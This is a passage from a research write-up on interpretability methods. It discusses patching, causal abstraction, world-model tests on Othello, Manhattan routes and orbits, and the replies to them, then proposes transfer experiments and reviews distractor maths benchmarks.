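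In the late-question design, the most obvious backup for the record is the problem text. Suppose the patched record links Z to W, but E's line still contains X. The model may take X from E's line and start with it, even if it normally relies on the record.

The experimenter could stop the question and solution tokens from attending to E's line, then ask for Z without patching anything. Z's line mentions only E, so if the model still starts with X more often than with W, it must have stored something about E's definition or the whole chain at other positions. Blocking attention to a different line of the same length would show how much damage the blocking itself does. A positive result would show that the stored information is sufficient when E's line is unavailable, but not that the model relies on it over the text when both are available.

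### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing the hidden states that correspond to a variable has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm. For example, the algorithm might first trace all the dependencies, then use them to answer whichever question follows.

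Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, a hidden state that produces it. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and choose a new hidden state that gives the required output.

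Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, complex maps matched an algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance during training.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but that map may not work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed on the new names. The iGSM design has a fixed set of quantities, so the experimenter would instead hold out some patterns of dependence, learn a linear patch on the rest, and test it on the held-out patterns. The experimenter should also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. If a patch works there, the dependency comes from the map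 rather than the model.

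## Transfer and behaviour: whether the model can use what it encodes

If a model encodes unneeded dependencies because it has learned a reusable skill, it should need fewer examples than a similar model without the encoding to learn a new task that requires those dependencies. Of the three explanations, only the general reasoning one depends on this prediction. Ye and colleagues suggested such transfer but did not test it.

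V-probing comes close to such a test. It adapts a network to report whether A depends on B, which iGSM never asks, and it works better on a trained network than on a random one. But the probes had millions of training examples, so their scores don't show how quickly the network learned the task. A random network also lacks everything else training provides, such as familiarity with the names and sentence patterns. For evidence on learning from few examples, we have to look at other kinds of data.

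### Two routes to the same place

A model can predict well without tracking the situation its text describes. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions while storing nothing about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that checking single moves is not enough to show that a model tracks the board.

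One study trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each test used two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so any continuation that is valid after one is also valid after the other. It sampled up to 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. If any turn had a probability of 1% or less, the model failed on that pair.

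| Training routes | Probe reads the current intersection | Passes the same-place test | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, random detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-path models were trained only on drivers who kept to the best route, so detours gave them unfamiliar histories. But if their predictions had relied only on the current intersection and the destination, those histories would not have affected them. Although the current intersection was decodable, the models did not rely on it enough to recover from a detour.

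The random-walk model failed half of the same-place tests but handled these detours well. The test is strict, since a model fails if it gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the model will fail in practice.

In Othello, a model trained on championship games passed the same-board version of the test 0% of the time, while one trained on random games passed 98% of the time. The random-game model therefore treats different move orders that lead to the same board as nearly equivalent when it predicts moves. This result does not show whether such a model would use the board to learn something new.

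### Learning from a hundred examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an "inductive bias probe". For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences. They then examined its predictions for other sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. A model that learns in terms of boards should give the same prediction for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and its predictions for different boards should not consistently match. They scored the model on each criterion from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

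They also fine-tuned the models on three ordinary tasks about the board. The last column shows their accuracy on one of these, deciding which colour has more discs. Each cell gives the result first for an untrained network, then for one that had learned to predict Othello moves.

| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards kept apart | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
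| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models have a poor inductive bias towards the board, although at least 99% of their top predictions are legal moves. Pretraining did not improve the transformer's first score and made its second worse, but it reduced the error rate on the disc-counting task from about 25% to 4%. The transformer therefore learned something useful in pretraining that the two scores do not capture.

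The paper also reports that models with better scores transfer better, citing unsigned correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three board tasks and a ratio that combines the two scores. Recalculating from the published figures gives the same sizes, to within rounding, but all three correlations are negative, so models with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. The untrained RNN has an extreme ratio, but the five pretrained networks alone also give correlations of about −0.6 to −0.7. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use what it has learned.

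One likely reason is that the labels are random. A model might represent every board accurately but tend to predict the same label for boards that differ by one disc. That tendency is sensible for most real tasks, but here it lowers the second score.

The transformer scored 0.46 at keeping two different boards apart when they allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they allowed different ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern. Distinctions that had helped to predict the next move therefore carried over to new learning better than those that had not. This fits the gradient results of Rofin and colleagues, who found that squares with no effect on the legal moves get little or no direct training signal.

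### Orbits without forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force for 1% of the points, but its force predictions were poor.

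Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 other systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance. A simple comparison method, given the masses, positions and velocities directly, recovered Newton's law every time.

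The comparison was not quite fair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The transformer could learn very little about that mass from the trajectories, although two labelled points from each test orbit gave it some indirect information. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal both masses, and the fitted formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

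Two replies appeared in February 2026. In one, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the model already had. In their replication, a linear probe on a deeper layer of the frozen network predicted forces that correlated with the true ones at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. Information about speed and distance had weakened in the layers that changed most. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

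That explanation may hold for the solar-system experiment, but it doesn't cover the formulas, which came from systems with star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's. The two results can also both be correct, because the probe shows that force is easy to read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use force when learning from limited data.

Internò and colleagues also found the opposite problem in simulations of a supernova, where the original models predicted badly. Their linear probe on the frozen networks recovered almost nothing about the energy (a correlation of about 0.2 at best), but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. They conclude that fine-tuning added information the network did not already encode. However, two probes more flexible than the linear one reached 0.48 and 0.64 on frozen networks, so some of the information may already have been there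 in a form that is harder to extract.

The other reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could read.

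| Past positions available | Probe R² for force | Probe R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the model is given two positions, it has to work from local motion, which depends on the force. When it is given 100, it can fit an ellipse and continue it, and its predictions were more accurate. It then has little need for the force and encodes it less precisely, as we would expect from the training-data explanation. Liu and colleagues tested their models only with probes, so we don't know whether the two-position model would learn new tasks about forces faster.

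### Why a readable variable may not guide learning

A probe can read a variable perfectly even when fine-tuning barely uses it. Suppose a frozen network supplies two features, a and b, and a new output layer predicts w₁a + w₂b, with both weights starting at zero. The correct label y is 1 or −1. Feature a encodes the variable we care about, but weakly, so a = 0.1y. Feature b strongly encodes something else that happens to match the label in the small training set, so b = y there.

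Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so w₂ grows ten times as fast as w₁. The feature b is also ten times as large as a, so it contributes 100 times as much to the prediction, however long training lasts. On a new input where a and b disagree, the model's prediction follows b. A probe trained on varied data, where b does not match the label, would still read a without error.

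Unneeded dependencies could easily be in the same position as *a*. Lampinen and colleagues found that features which are harder to compute account for much less of the variation in a network's hidden states, even when the network needs them. A few dozen examples may therefore not be enough to make a model rely on a weakly encoded dependency instead of a shortcut, such as whether two names occur in the same sentence. More varied examples would remove the shortcut, so an experiment has to measure performance at many training set sizes.

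### A transfer experiment for dependencies

A proposed new task gives a model an iGSM problem and asks whether one quantity would have to be recalculated if another changed. In the backpack problem, a change to C affects S, P, T, F and R. The original question, which asks about T, stays in its usual place in the text, and F and R are irrelevant to it. The experimenter scores pairs like F and C separately and balances the examples so that half of the answers are "yes" and whether two quantities appear in the same sentence does not predict the answer.

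The main comparison uses two models that are as similar as possible, both trained on problems that list each quantity before its inputs, with the loss computed only on the solutions. One model reads the question last, so it has to prepare for any question, while the other reads it first and doesn't need the irrelevant dependencies. The two should solve ordinary problems equally well, and a probe that doesn't append names should confirm that only the question-last model encodes the irrelevant dependencies. If both models encode them, circuit sharing becomes more plausible, but this comparison can no longer test what the encoding contributes.

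Two further networks serve as baselines. An untrained network of the same size shows how hard the task is to learn from scratch. A "copying" network is trained on the same problems, but only to list the numbers in them, so it learns the names and sentences without having to trace any dependencies. Without the copying network, an advantage over the untrained network might reflect little more than familiarity with the vocabulary, as it might in Vafa and colleagues' Othello tasks.

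The experimenter then fine-tunes a fresh copy of each network on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with several random samples at each size, and measures how many examples each network needs to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 90%. A control task with the same question format, such as whether C's line comes before F's, measures any advantage from the format. If the question-last model needs one eighth as many examples as its paired model on the dependency task and half as many on the control task, the format probably does not explain the whole advantage.

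Changing the wording tests how general the skill is. A second version describes water flowing between tanks, with names new to all the networks, and asks which tanks a blockage would affect. Before this test, all the networks get the same short training on the new names.

| Explanation | Original wording | Tanks and new names |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Question-last model learns faster than its partner | Advantage remains |
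| Training data | Question-last model learns faster than its partner | Advantage shrinks or disappears |
| Byproduct, input traces | No advantage over the copying network | No advantage over the copying network |
| Byproduct, shared circuit | Both models probably learn faster than the copying network, at about the same rate | Depends on how general the circuit is |

Because full fine-tuning can overwrite an encoding or build a new one, the experimenter should also run a version that freezes the network and trains only a small classifier on hidden states saved before the new question appears. If the question-last model has an advantage with full fine-tuning but not with the frozen states, it probably traces dependencies well on demand without storing them beforehand in a readable form.

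An advantage in both versions could still come from something other than the encoding. To check, the experimenter could remove the probed directions from the question-last model before fine-tuning, and remove the same number of random directions from another copy. If the encoding is responsible, only removing the probed directions should slow learning much.

### Distracting information

Benchmarks with distracting information test whether an unneeded fact changes a model's answer. GSM-IC (2023) added sentences from templates to school maths problems, and GSM-NoOp (2024) added remarks that sound relevant but have no effect on the answer. Many models did much worse with the additions. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes irrelevant conditions as a critical challenge, but it bases this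 on the earlier benchmarks, whose scores don't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the distractors are easy to spot. One problem about a pet shop's cats mentions the humidity, and a model could learn that sentences about humidity never matter. Their method uses a language model to write distractors that fit the story. In one example, Mark has 10 yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together. The question asks for the number of flowers, and the distractor says there are half as many trees as flowers.

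The answer is 10 + 18 + 7 = 35, and the trees are irrelevant (there would be 17.5 of them). A model could answer 35 whether it worked out 17.5 and left it out, recorded only that the trees depend on the flowers, or did not relate the sentence about the trees to anything. Shalev Merin's experiment with the park benches shows that a model can encode an irrelevant detail and ignore it.

Wrong answers are not much more informative. An answer of 52.5 would suggest that the model had added the trees to the flowers, but it could have calculated the number of trees while writing the solution rather than while reading the problem. In another of Yang and colleagues' problems, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and a medium pizza has 12 slices. A model that answers 60 instead of 48 has probably added the 12, but it could do that without encoding that the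 12 belongs to a medium pizza if it tends to use every number it reads. Many other wrong answers could come from arithmetic mistakes or from the longer text.

A model might even fail because it did not encode the unneeded dependency. To leave out the trees for the right reason, it has to determine that the trees depend on the flowers and not the other way round. A model that encodes such relations accurately should therefore be less likely to use distractors in its solution. One could test this by probing for the distractor's dependencies before the solution begins and checking whether wrong answers are concentrated in the problems where the probe gets those dependencies wrong.
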